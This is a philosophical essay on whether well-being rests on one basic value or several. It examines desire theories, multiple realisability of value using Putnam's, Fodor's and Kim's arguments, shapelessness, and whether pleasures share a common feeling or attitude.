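Ana wants quiet and Ben wants company, each for its own sake. On the desire theory of well-being, quiet is good for Ana because she wants it, and it would stop being good for her if she stopped wanting it. The same is true of company for Ben. This looks like the clearest case of non-foundational pluralism. A hedonist has to tell Ana that quiet is good only as a source of pleasure. If she objects that she cares about the quiet itself, a desire theorist can agree with her.

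Mason's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a person who desires hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge. She wants the doughnut for what doughnuts are like, not as a means to anything else. Her desires also explain how the three rank. If she prefers knowledge to a bath on Monday and a bath to knowledge on Friday, their value to her changes too, and no feature of baths or knowledge is needed to explain the change.

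The example does not quite fit Mason's definition of non-foundational pluralism, in which the many values contribute to a single, more fundamental value. She writes that desire confers value on the doughnut without the doughnut contributing to another value. Counting good-makers avoids this problem, because the only one here is being wanted. The count is the same whether the good thing is the doughnut or the state of getting a doughnut one wants. It would change if different desires gave rise to different sorts of value, as Amartya Sen has suggested they might.

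In *Subjective theories of well-being*, Heathwood (2014) asks whether we want things because it is good to have them, or whether it is good to have them because we want them, adapting a question Socrates asked about the gods. To support the second view, he imagines Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is a basic good and dutifully works through an entomology textbook. Henry learns a vast amount about insects, but it is hard to believe that he is better off, since he does not care about any of it, never will, and has no use for it.

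### Griffin and informed desire

Some desires also seem to do nothing for the people who satisfy them. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, mentions the urge to knock down icicles and the compulsion to wash one's hands. He also discusses a traveller who meets a sick stranger on a train and wants him to be cured. If the stranger recovers, many versions of the desire theory imply that the traveller's own life has gone better, even if she never hears of it. Desire theorists often respond by counting only informed or rational desires. Mason argues that limits of this kind may turn the theory into foundational pluralism, roughly as follows:

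1. If every desire counts, some worthless or harmful things are good for the people who want them.
2. A plausible desire theory must therefore exclude some desires.
3. Something has to explain why those desires do not count.
4. If the explanation is that their objects are not worth wanting, then some things have or lack value independently of desire.
5. In that case, being wanted is not the only basic good-maker.

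James Griffin saw the danger in 1986, while defending an informed-desire account of well-being. He wrote that once desires have to be informed, attention shifts from the fact that someone wants a thing to the features that make it desirable, and the theory may become plausible only by "ceasing to be" a desire account. He responded that there is "no priority" between desire and understanding. For example, a woman might see finishing her life's work as an accomplishment that would give her life weight and substance. To see it that way is already to want it, so she does not first understand it coldly and then form a desire to finish. Nor does she begin with a blind desire that makes the work look valuable.

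Mason takes this to suggest that Griffin is a foundational pluralist, since features other than desire help to make things valuable, but she leaves the question open in her main text. In one note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she classes him as a foundational monist whose basic value is the fulfilment of informed desire, and in another she calls the view in his later book *Value Judgment* "more identifiable as foundational pluralism".

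"No priority" does not by itself imply pluralism, because two conditions can together make up a single good-maker. Heathwood describes hybrid theories, on which a thing benefits a person only if she has a favourable attitude to it, such as wanting or liking it, and it has some value or special status independent of her attitude. If everything good for people were good because they wanted it and it developed their human nature, one compound explanation would cover every case.

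Griffin's position therefore depends on what his informed people see in the things they want. They see weight and substance in accomplishment, and presumably something else in enjoyment. If these features have no common explanation, there are several basic good-makers, even if none benefits anyone without desire. This seems the more natural reading, and Griffin said that the desire account was compatible with a strong form of value pluralism.

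By 1998, in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, Griffin was using a list of what enhances life to decide which desires count. He wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish but denies that their flourishing will make his own life better, because the fulfilment of this desire does not fit under any of the list's headings, such as happiness, knowledge and accomplishment. Given Mason's argument, we would expect an account of informed desire to develop in this way.

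### Whether full information is a neutral limit

A desire theorist could try to avoid the argument with a procedure that does not mention the value of anything. On John Rawls's account, the ideal life for a person is the one she would prefer on the whole if she had full information and full deliberative rationality. That description does not imply that quiet is better than knocking down icicles. It also does not make knowledge a basic good, since Ana could benefit from what she would want if informed, even if she never had the information.

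In simple cases, information only corrects a mistake about whether an option has the feature a person wants. For example, someone who mistakes acid for beer wants beer, and that desire is enough to explain why the acid is no good to them, without appealing to any further value.

The limit might even be unnecessary. Murphy (1999) gives reasons to reconsider the consensus among desire theorists that their view must appeal to hypothetical desires of this kind. Mariqueo-Russell, in a dissertation at Birkbeck, defends a theory based on all of people's actual desires and argues that the usual counterexamples do not undermine it. If that is right, Mason's argument fails at the first step, because there are no desires that desire theorists need to exclude.

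Information is harder to treat as neutral when it would change what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose Ben would lose his taste for parties if he knew vividly what decades of quiet reading were like. Why should the preference he would then have settle what is good for him, when he has never had it? If the reason is that informed people are better at recognising what is worth wanting, their preferences are evidence of a value that was already there, as on the jury reading of Mill. A desire theorist can instead hold that what is good for Ben is simply whatever he would want if he were informed. This keeps the theory monist, but only if its defender accepts that this is so even when the informed preferences look wrong.

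Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Perhaps no fact would change this person's mind. Rawls accepted that such a life could be good for the person living it. A theorist who replies that no fully rational person would want to count grass is using "rational" to mean something like "sensitive to what is worth doing", which brings in a further value.

Raibley doubts that the procedure is clear enough to use. He asks what full information amounts to, whether it would improve people's preferences in the intended way, and whether we should consult a person at 18, 50 or 85, since the answers might differ. Talk of "improving" preferences need not assume a standard of value separate from desire. Philosophers test every theory of well-being against judgements about cases, and a monist can revise the procedure in response to those judgements without treating them as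 part of what makes things good. The revisions are suspicious only if nothing supports them apart from their results.

Other limits concern how a desire fits into a person's life. Raibley sets out a values-based theory on which a person benefits from knowingly realising her values, which are things she has stable favourable attitudes to, identifies with and uses to guide her decisions. This excludes a passing urge to knock down icicles without requiring anyone to judge icicles worthless. A person might value an activity, a friend and a principle, but all three would matter to her well-being for the same reason, so the theory is monist up to this point. However, many of its defenders think that pain and anxiety are also directly bad for people, in addition to the failure to realise their values. On Heathwood's way of counting, this second basic bad makes their version of the theory pluralist.

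### One name for several goods

A theory can also appear monist because it uses one word for several goods, as Mason warned might happen with "well-being". We can check for this by replacing the word with a list of the goods it covers. For example, "only well-being is good" might become "only pleasure, health and achievement are good". If the new sentence explains everything the old one did, the theory was monist in name only.

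Mill's use of "happiness" raises the same suspicion. In a passage of *Utilitarianism* that Saunders discusses, Mill writes that happiness has many different ingredients, each desirable in itself. He says that music and health are parts of happiness rather than means to "a collective something" with that name. If music is part of happiness because it is pleasant, then pleasure explains why the other ingredients are parts of it too. But people use "pleasure" for activities as well as states of mind, as when someone says that punting is one of her pleasures. Saunders is inclined to think that Mill meant activities, in which case "happiness" might just be the name of a list. But he adds that reading or punting could hardly be a pleasure for someone who did not enjoy it, so the items may still have enjoyment in common.

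A perfectionist and a bare-list theorist, who thinks that each item is good in its own right, could both accept the five goods on Griffin's list but would have different grounds for changing it. If they learned that enjoyment plays no part in developing any characteristically human trait, the perfectionist would have to remove it, whereas the bare-list theorist could keep it. To decide whether to add play, the perfectionist would investigate whether it develops human nature, while the bare-list theorist could only consider whether it is good in its own right.

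A shared explanation makes a theory monist only if it adds something to the claim that the items are good. Griffin's later list contains whatever enhances life, but enhancing a life just means making it better, so this does not explain why any item belongs on the list. Some forms of perfectionism have the same weakness. According to Heathwood, perfectionists may value traits because they are essential to human beings or distinctive of them, or simply because they are excellences in their own right. The first two reasons appeal to human nature, which gives the traits something in common, but if the traits share nothing except being excellent, the theory is another bare list.

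Critics of pluralism complain that a bare list looks random, because nothing explains why it includes these five goods and not virtue or self-respect. As Heathwood presents the objection, pluralists who have no criterion for inclusion leave something important unexplained. If they do have one, they have named the single feature that makes the items good and have become monists. Pluralists can answer that if there are several basic goods, nothing further explains them, and that demanding an explanation assumes that monism is true. Heathwood is not fully satisfied, because all else being equal, a theory that leaves less unexplained is more likely to be true.

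He thinks that pluralists may do better to ask monists the same question. A hedonist has to say why pleasure is the only good, and that may be no easier. The perfectionist can explain why understanding and friendship are both on her list, but she may have no more to say about why developing human nature is good for people than her colleague has about why friendship is.

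## What it is for a value to be multiply realisable

Philosophers of mind call a property multiply realisable if it can be present in virtue of different underlying conditions in different cases. Pain is a long-discussed example, since it seems to occur in animals with very different brains. Pleasure may be another. When Ana enjoys an evening by the stove and Ben enjoys a party, a hedonist finds the same basic good in both, though what is going on inside them may differ a good deal.

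### Pain, hunger and money

In the middle of the twentieth century, some materialists identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, explains that a brain-state theorist has to find one physical and chemical state that a mammal, a reptile or an octopus is in when, and only when, it is in pain. No creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state, and any alien that could feel pain would have to be capable of being in it.

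Putnam accepted that evolution might have arrived at a single brain state for pain in different species, since the octopus and the mammal have almost the same eye structure, though their eyes evolved separately and from different kinds of cell. But the theory that mental states are brain states covers every mental state, so one exception would refute it. If a hungry mammal and a hungry octopus are in different brain states, hunger is not a brain state. Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which we identify by its place in the organisation of the whole animal: what sensory signals cause it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour follows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the parallel example of a "copy" command in software, which runs on many sorts of hardware although no single physical process occurs in all of them.

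Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics. Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that any law of physics would contain such a list. He still accepted that every particular exchange is a physical event. Similarly, Ana's enjoyment this evening could be nothing more than an event in her brain, even if enjoyment does not always consist in the same brain condition.

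The octopus example does not show that Ana and Ben differ in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple realisability, which requires only that different realisers are possible, from multiple realisation, which requires that they actually occur. Ana and Ben have the same kind of brain. Neuroscientists study macaques to understand human vision, and they compare brain scans across people, which would make little sense if each brain worked in its own way. But other brain regions sometimes take over a function after an injury, though usually less well. How much the realisers of enjoyment differ between two people is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how finely we describe both the enjoyment and the brain.

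### Realisation and its neighbours

A realiser of a property is a condition whose presence on some occasion "counts as, or constitutes" the presence of that property (Kim 1992, *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*). Whether a condition counts usually depends on the setting too. For example, signing your name on a slip of paper counts as a payment only if the slip is a cheque and there are banks.

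A realiser of pleasure is a condition that constitutes it, which is different from a cause. A walk causes Ana's pleasure, but the pleasure is distinct from the walk, and a hot bath might have caused it instead. Her pleasure could have been present without the walk, but not without some condition that constitutes it. Fodor gives a related reason for keeping the two relations apart. If mental events were only causally correlated with physical events, they might be extra events that physics does not cover, which a materialist wants to deny. The variety of things people enjoy is therefore no evidence that pleasure is multiply realisable, just as boiling is the same process whether the water is heated over gas or a wood fire.

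A realiser of a property also differs from a more specific form of it. Scarlet and crimson are specific forms of red, and they differ in hue, which is also what makes them both red. Realisers can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the property they realise. Payments of £20 and £10 are specific forms of payment, because they differ in how much money changes hands. A cheque for £10 and a £10 note are realisers of a £10 payment, and their differences in shape and weight have nothing to do with how much someone has paid. By this standard, mild and intense pleasure are specific forms of pleasure. Calm and excited pleasure are harder to classify. They might be specific forms of one feeling, as Blum's comparison of pleasures with shapes suggests, or different conditions that both count as pleasure.

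Finally, a part differs from a realiser. If Ana's life is good because it contains both friendship and knowledge, each is a good part of one good life. Goodness would be multiply realised if one life were good in virtue of friendship alone and another in virtue of knowledge alone. The two relations can overlap, however, because features of the parts can together realise a feature of the whole. A gas has a temperature in virtue of how its molecules move, although no single molecule has a temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Carl Gillett has argued that critics of multiple realisability overlook such cases because they assume that a property and its realiser must belong to the same thing.

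### Which property has several realisers

Heathwood says that if pluralism is true and several kinds of thing are basically good, goodness is multiply realisable, which makes it harder to identify with any one non-evaluative property. The reasoning is like Putnam's. Suppose friendship and knowledge are both basically good for people. If being good for someone were the same property as being a friendship, everything good for people would be a friendship, and knowledge would not be good for them. The same problem arises for any other item on a pluralist's list of basic goods. A hedonist does not face this difficulty and can try to identify goodness with pleasantness, though Moore would still ask whether what is pleasant is good.

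But the hedonist can also use multiple realisability to explain how one value could look like many. Ana's pleasure and Ben's could have different realisers and still both be good simply because they are pleasant. The hedonist accepts variety in what realises a single value, whereas the pluralist accepts variety in the values themselves.

| | Hedonist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Value property | being good for someone | being good for someone |
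| Good-maker | pleasantness in every case | friendship in one case, knowledge in another |
| What the good-maker consists in | perhaps one condition in Ana and another in Ben | whatever friendship and knowledge each consist in |

We cannot tell whether the claim that "value is multiply realisable" supports pluralism until we know which property has several realisers. If goodness itself is realised by different basic good-makers, foundational pluralism is true, but if a single good-maker is realised by different conditions in different people, monism may still be true.

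In *Structuring Wellbeing*, Frugé describes a theory that seems to belong on both sides. He separates the grounds of a value from what connects those grounds to the value. A height of over six storeys makes a building illegal, but only because a local law limits buildings to five. The height is the ground of the illegality, and the law connects the two. In his theory of well-being, a person's valuing something makes the connection. Quiet itself makes Ana's life better because she values it, and company makes Ben's life better because he values it. Frugé calls this pluralism about grounds and monism about connections. L. W. Sumner had earlier held that welfare can have many sources but must have a single nature.

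This theory is closer to the monism of the desire theorists than Frugé's label implies. Quiet benefits Ana without being a means to anything else, which suggests that the theory is a form of foundational pluralism. But quiet and company both make a life better because of the same kind of attitude, whereas basic good-makers have no common source for their power to make a life better.

### Whether goodness could still be a natural property

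Heathwood is right to claim only that pluralism makes reduction harder, because scientists have reduced properties that are multiply realised. Temperature is a standard example. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. Even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

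David Lewis explained how this is possible with a lottery example. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 can all be true, though they sound contradictory, if there is one winning number per week and 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

A pluralist who wanted to treat goodness this way would have to decide what it is relative to. A sample of matter is normally a solid or a gas, and once we know which, we know what its temperature consists in. But Ana may enjoy a friendship and learn something on the same evening, so it is not enough to say what goodness is "in Ana". The pluralist would have to say that goodness is one property in a friendship and another in a piece of knowledge. We can then ask what the two have in common that makes them both goodness, just as Ned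 Block asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Temperature has a good answer, since two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they consist of. Pluralists who want to reduce goodness need an equally good answer, though those who agree with Moore that goodness is not a natural property do not need one.

### Jade and the argument that one value is really several

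So far, a monist can accept that one good-maker has different realisers in different people. Jaegwon Kim's discussion of jade suggests an objection. "Jade" turned out to name two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of samples of jade have all been green, and we then discover that every one was jadeite. We should no longer think that the samples support the claim that jade is green, because they are no evidence about nephrite.

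If such evidence did support the general claim, we could confirm almost anything. Green samples of jadeite would support the claim that everything that is either jadeite or a swan is green, which implies that swans are green. Kim notes that some divisions are harmless. We could divide emeralds into African and non-African ones, and green African emeralds would still be evidence about the rest, because emeralds everywhere are alike in the relevant ways. Jade is a problem because its two minerals are so different.

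He thinks that pain may be in the same position. Experiments might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make human beings anxious. If Martians felt pain in virtue of quite different wiring, however, we should not expect the result to hold for them. There could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no single science of pain. We can adapt his argument to happiness, treating it for the moment as a value:

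1. Ana is happy in virtue of one condition, and Ben is happy in virtue of another.
2. The two conditions differ greatly in their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about.
3. A person's happiness on a given occasion has exactly the causal powers of the condition that realises it.
4. States belong to one kind only to the extent that they have similar causal powers.
5. Therefore, Ana's happiness and Ben's happiness belong to different kinds.
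6. If they belong to different kinds, they are different values.
7. Therefore, "happiness" is one name for two values.

Kim defends the third premise by arguing that, if it were false, a mental state would have new causal powers that didn't come from its physical basis, which he thinks no serious physicalist could accept. The fourth premise is a principle about how sciences classify things. Even if we grant both, the argument still needs the first two premises, which are empirical claims about Ana and Ben, and comparisons with Martians don't support them.

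The sixth premise is the weakest, and it is not Kim's. Kim concludes that multiply realised kinds are unfit for scientific laws, but it is not obvious that values must be fit for them. A coin can jam a lock and a cheque cannot, but either can settle a debt of £1, which is what matters to an accountant. Likewise, a hedonist will classify states by whether they are pleasant, because she thinks pleasantness is what makes them good.

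The brain condition that constitutes Ana's pleasure seems to matter only because, in her, it amounts to pleasure. Suppose the same condition were produced in a tissue sample in a laboratory, or in a creature in which it has nothing to do with enjoyment. Hardly anyone would think that it still made some life better. This counts against a possible objection, that the realisers make each state good and pleasantness contributes nothing of its own.

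Part of the jade example does matter in practice. If all our evidence about what sustains happiness came from people like Ana, and Ben's happiness had a very different realiser, the evidence might not apply to him. A doctor or a government could be wrong to assume that it did, even if happiness were a single value.

### Unity of function

The most direct reply to the jade argument is that the different states have the same function. Kim grants that all pains may share the same typical connections with inputs, behaviour and other mental states, even if they have nothing in common internally. Similarly, one might say that Ana's and Ben's states are both happiness because each steadies the person's mood, holds their attention and makes setbacks easier to bear. Whether that is the right description of happiness depends on which theory of happiness is correct.

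The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a dilemma that Lawrence Shapiro poses for this kind of reply. If two things differ only in features that don't affect how they do their job, they are not really different realisations. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for example, remove corks in the same way. If the two things do differ in features that affect how they do their job, few interesting generalisations will hold of both. We may be able to say only that mousetraps can catch mice, or that eyes enable animals to see, and Shapiro finds such laws "numbingly dull".

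A monist about happiness can accept either side of the dilemma. If Ana's and Ben's states share everything that matters to the function, happiness is one thing and the jade argument fails at its first two premises. If the states share only a little, the psychology of happiness may be uninteresting, but the monist needs only one shared feature that explains why each state is good.

A function described in terms of its value would not explain why anything is good, just as Griffin's "whatever enhances life" would not. A functional reply therefore supports monism only if we can describe the function without mentioning goodness and it still seems to be the reason the states are good. Mark Couch warns that octopus and primate eyes have similar functions but not the same one. Both see, but they have different pigments and retinas, focus light differently, and respond to different stimuli. Two people's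 happiness might likewise be only similar in function.

### Unity of explanation

Another reply is that using one word for many realisers is justified if it lets us explain things that a separate account of each realiser would not. Zenon Pylyshyn's example is an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that he will dial 1 next because we know what he saw, what he believes about the emergency number and what he intends. A record of his nerve signals and muscle contractions would not give us the general rule that people in his position dial 911, since people can learn the number, notice an accident and dial in indefinitely many physically different ways.

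Happiness often explains why people keep returning to a place or activity. Ana keeps going back to the cabin and Ben keeps going to parties because each is happy there. If we replaced this explanation with separate accounts of their brains, we would miss what the two patterns have in common. Kim would ask why the same rule about happiness should hold for both of them if their brains work differently. But such rules can hold across very different underlying conditions, as rules about temperature do, and McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion that multiply realised kinds are not proper scientific kinds.

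This reply preserves happiness as a psychological kind but does not show that happiness is a basic good-maker. Habit also explains why people return to the same places, but few philosophers would count habit as a basic good.

### A disjunctive property

One could also accept that the shared property is a disjunction. Kim argues that many functionalists are already committed to this. If three brain states can fill the role of pain, then having some state that fills the role is just having the first, the second or the third.

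The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson is the best-known defender of a similar view in ethics. We could describe, in non-evaluative terms, every way in which something could be good, and join the descriptions with "or". This long description may be endless, but it fits all good things and nothing else, in every possible situation. Jackson holds that if the same things have two properties in every possible situation, those properties are one property, so goodness is the property that the long description picks out. Some philosophers deny that two such properties must be the same. For example, every triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, yet having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different features.

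The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism reports Thomson's objection that being good in one way or another is not an interesting property. This objection applies at least as well to Jackson's list. Kim adds that two things can share a disjunctive property without resembling each other at all, whereas things that share two properties always resemble each other.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the property is needed for. A philosopher who wants goodness to be part of the natural world may be content with a long and shapeless property, as long as it exists. But a monist needs the property to explain why each good thing is good, and an either-or property cannot do that, for the reason Tucker gave. Jackson's view offers pluralists a way to reduce goodness, but it does not turn their theory into monism.

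Kim also describes the more radical option of giving up the property and keeping only the concept. All English speakers may share a concept of jade, with common tests for applying the word, even though jade is not a single mineral. If "happiness" were like this, we could go on using the word, but a theory that took happiness to be the one basic value would not have identified a basic value.

### Whether evaluative kinds have a shape

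Jackson's long description raises the question of whether good things share anything that we could recognise without using evaluative words. According to the shapelessness thesis, as Väyrynen defines it in *Shapelessness in Context*, no non-evaluative similarity unites the things to which an evaluative term applies. Cruelty is a plausible example. A joke, a long silence and an expensive present can all be cruel, and someone with no idea of what is bad about cruelty might find nothing to connect them.

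"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that seems to both describe and evaluate. Some philosophers think that the description cannot be separated from the evaluation. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that these philosophers are committed to shapelessness, the view that no non-evaluative pattern unites all cruel acts, since such a pattern would let an opponent separate the two.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin their reply by noting that descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she did it to save a life, and decide she acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original view. Jackson, Pettit and Smith hold that words apply to things because of how those things are, and that shapelessness conflicts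 with this.

The reply is strongest when we consider how people learn evaluative words. Children hear "cruel" used of a few dozen acts and soon apply it to new ones, mostly in agreement with everyone else. This would be hard to explain if the acts had no pattern. A defender of shapelessness can answer that the pattern is real but evaluative, so children learn it by seeing what is bad about such acts. The critic will then ask how children can see this if all they ever observe is jokes, silences and presents. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defence of shapelessness against the argument.

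Foundational pluralism is compatible with either view about whether good things have a shape. If the basic goods are pleasure, friendship and knowledge, and we can recognise each of them without evaluative words, then good things have a shape with three parts, which a child could learn. Pluralists are closer to shapelessness if their lists contain items such as "accomplishment". Counting blades of grass takes effort and skill, but most people need to ask whether it is worth doing before they call it an accomplishment.

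If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness is not special to values either, since he explains the apparent lack of pattern by general factors that are not specific to evaluation. Monetary exchanges, for example, share no physical pattern, but economists do not conclude that money is a value or that there are several basic kinds of money.

### Four ways in which Ana and Ben may differ

People often say that Ana and Ben "find happiness in different ways" or "have different values", and either phrase could describe several situations.

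Ana and Ben may differ in what causes the same state. Quiet has the effect on Ana that company has on Ben, and at their happiest both are in the same condition. This is the simplest version of the hedonist's account. It is compatible with a single basic value, and it involves no multiple realisation, because the cabin and the party are only causes of that condition.

They may differ in what constitutes the value. Perhaps Ana's happiness consists in being calm and Ben's in being exhilarated, and neither state causes some further feeling that both people share. Of the four differences, only this one is multiple realisation in the strict sense. There can still be one basic value if calm and exhilaration are both good because they are happiness, or because of something else they have in common. If calm is good because it is calm and exhilaration is good because it is exhilaration, there are two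 basic values, and "happiness" is a name for both.

Ana and Ben may give different weights to the same goods. Suppose both care about quiet and company, but Ana would give up three hours of company for an hour of quiet, and Ben would do the reverse. A hedonist can say that an hour of quiet gives Ana three times as much pleasure as an hour of company. The weights then measure how much pleasure each good produces, and the difference between Ana and Ben is again in what causes their pleasure. If quiet and company are both basic goods, the weights may instead reflect how much each is worth in itself. Pluralists can then disagree about whether the correct weights are the same for everyone. Eden Lin, whose view Frugé discusses, thinks that the same things are basically good for everyone and that we should calculate their value in the same way for each person. On that view, if Ana's and Ben's trade-offs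 express what they think each good is worth in itself, at least one of them is mistaken.

They may also have different beliefs about the options. Ben might avoid the cabin because he thinks it has no heating, and Ana might avoid the party because she expects to know nobody there. If they would choose alike once they knew the facts, their choices are not evidence of a difference in what is good for them. This explanation is compatible with there being one basic value or many. Ana and Ben have each tried the other's weekend, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, Ben may have gone in bad weather, and Ana may have picked a bad party.

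Real people often differ in several of these ways at once, and any of them can lead to the same choice. Ana might stay at the cabin because quiet pleases her more than company, because her happiness consists in calm, and because she wrongly believes Ben has invited his whole office.

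## Whether happiness is one thing in different people

A hot bath, a finished proof and a good joke are all pleasant, but they do not seem to share a feeling. The bath feels warm and drowsy, the proof brings a sense that everything fits, and the joke brings a moment's amusement. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. A hedonist says that pleasantness makes both Ana's evening by the stove and Ben's evening at the party good, which assumes that pleasantness is one thing. But if nothing unites the bath and the joke when the same person enjoys both, we can hardly assume that something unites Ana's pleasure with Ben's.

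The problem applies to both sorts of pleasure that Heathwood distinguishes. The bath gives sensory pleasure, while finishing the proof gives attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is the case.

### A feeling that pleasures share

The simplest theory is that pleasure is a distinct sensation, like the smell of a rose, and that the bath and the proof both cause it. John Locke thought that nobody could define this sensation and that people know it only by having it. On this theory, Ana and Ben can be in exactly the same state, and amounts of pleasure are easy to understand because they depend on the sensation's intensity and duration. If we multiply the two, three hours at an intensity of 4 and two hours at an intensity of 6 both come to 12.

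The theory also implies that someone could feel pleasure and nothing else. Heathwood imagines a person in an isolation tank who has no sensations until we expose her to the smell of basil. She could presumably smell basil and nothing else, but it is much harder to imagine her feeling pleasure without taking pleasure in anything.

In 1930 the philosopher C. D. Broad proposed that pleasantness is a tone that other experiences have, on a scale from very pleasant through neutral to very unpleasant. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A trumpet and a jackhammer sound different but can be equally loud, and nobody hears loudness without hearing a sound. If pleasantness is like this, it is no surprise that it never occurs alone, and the bath and the joke could share it while differing in every other way.

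Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, was not persuaded. When sorting sounds by volume, we could group a loud bell with a loud horn because we can hear what they have in common. He thought we find no such common quality in pleasant experiences when we introspect. Kagan could answer that people do rank their experiences by pleasantness, but they might instead be ranking them by how much they like them.

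Heathwood objects to the comparison with loudness. He dislikes the taste of olives and a man called Thorsten enjoys it, although the taste itself may be exactly the same for both. But two sensations of sound that are exactly alike in themselves must be equally loud. Broad's view can still be true if the link between taste and tone is merely causal, but then the tone starts to look like a separate sensation again. The example also assumes that two people can have the same taste sensation and differ only in enjoying it, which a defender of tones could deny. Rachels, in *Hedonic Value* (1998), argues that pleasantness belongs to the nature of an experience and does not consist in anybody's wanting or liking it. On that view, Thorsten's and Heathwood's experiences must feel different in some way, even if the flavour is the same.

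Crisp later adopted a theory of the felt kind, treating enjoyment as a general kind with many specific forms. On this view, the bath and the joke can feel very different and still both be ways of feeling good. Mitchell and Alexandrova, in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, cite his 2006 account as a hedonism with several irreducible kinds of pleasure. The account is still monist if the bath is good just because it feels good, but not if the bath is good because it feels good in its own particular way.

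Even if all enjoyment is of one general kind, its amounts need not be comparable. Squares and circles are both shapes, but neither has more shape than the other. On Crisp's later view, Ana and Ben are in the same general state, but we can compare how much of it each has only if feeling good also varies in degree along one scale, whatever form it takes.

### An attitude that pleasures share

Broad also considered the possibility that a pleasant experience is simply one that a person likes for its other qualities. In Heathwood's version, the bath is pleasant because the bather wants to be having those sensations while she is having them. The sensations of the bath and the joke then need not have anything in common. Pleasure also cannot occur alone, because there must be some experience to want. Thorsten and Heathwood can have the same taste sensation but different attitudes to it.

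On an older version of the theory, a pleasant experience is one the person wants to continue. Justin Gosling's counterexample was someone who enjoys a subtle whiff of scent but would feel sick at the thought of lingering over it. L. W. Sumner added that an experience might continue, as the person wanted, but no longer be enjoyable. Crisp's 2003 paper avoids both problems by making the object of the desire the present experience, just as it is.

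People can also want an experience without enjoying it. Crisp imagines an artist who finds creative work acutely stressful but wants the stress for its own sake because she thinks it valuable. He therefore says that people enjoy an experience only if their desire for it is a response to how it feels. A critic will ask what people respond to in the feel of a bath, if not that it feels good. If they respond to its feeling good, the common feeling has returned. Crisp can say that the bather responds to warmth and the reader to wit, and that the two have nothing further in common. He admits that much more needs to be said about which responses count.

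The theory becomes harder to distinguish from the desire theory of well-being once it covers attitudinal pleasure. Fred Feldman treats attitudinal pleasure as basic and does not define it. Heathwood thinks that being pleased that something is true is just wanting it to be true and believing that it is. A logician who is pleased that her proof is finished wants it to be finished and believes that it is. If so, pleasure is ultimately a kind of satisfied desire, and a theory that called pleasure the only good would really be a desire theory. Heathwood accepts this because he prefers the desire theory, and he advises anyone who wants to remain a hedonist to treat attitudinal pleasure as basic, as Feldman does.

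Crisp faced a similar difficulty. If wanting an experience can make it good for someone, why doesn't wanting a friendship make the friendship good for them? He answered that the thing must be an experience and the person must like it. Together, these conditions still form one compound good-maker. Crisp defends the restriction to experiences by appealing to the common intuition that well-being is a matter of conscious experience.

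On the attitude theory, Ana and Ben are in the same state in one respect, because each wants the experience they are having. How much pleasure each has depends on how strong that desire is. For Crisp, this strength includes both how readily a person chooses the thing over alternatives and how satisfied or disappointed they feel on getting or missing it. These can differ, for example if Ben turns down everything else to go to parties but hardly minds when one is cancelled. Crisp suggests a unit of one minute of experience that a person prefers, with a given strength, to having no experience. He thinks this would allow comparisons between people, but it requires some way of telling when Ana's desire is as strong as Ben's.

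Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster shows a consequence of measuring enjoyment by desire. An angel offers a soul a choice between the life of Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster with mild sensual pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. Crisp thinks a hedonist can still prefer Haydn's life, because some enjoyments may be worth more than any quantity of others. A reader might, for example, enjoy the wit of *Pride and Prejudice* so much that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing it. But suppose the angel also offers to make the soul want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly. Crisp accepts that the oyster's life could then be the better one, which most people will find hard to believe.

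### Pleasures with nothing in common

The remaining option is to accept that pleasures are plural. "Pleasure" might be like "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word for things that resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no single feature in common. This view fits what people notice when they compare the pleasure of a bath with that of a joke, and it requires no hidden sensation or special kind of wanting.

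The view that pleasures have nothing in common is a poor option for a monist, because a hedonist who accepts it cannot say that all pleasures are good for the same reason. The bath would be good because it is one sort of pleasure, and the joke because it is another. Hedonism would then be a foundational pluralism whose basic values are all called pleasures. Kim's argument about jade also suggested that happiness might be more than one thing, but it started from differences in the brain, whereas this argument starts from how pleasures feel.

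We could then compare amounts of happiness within a kind, such as the happiness from a short bath and a long one, but not straightforwardly between kinds. People give up a bath to see a comedian, but that shows only that they can choose between the two. They also choose between money and friendship without supposing that the two contain different amounts of the same thing.

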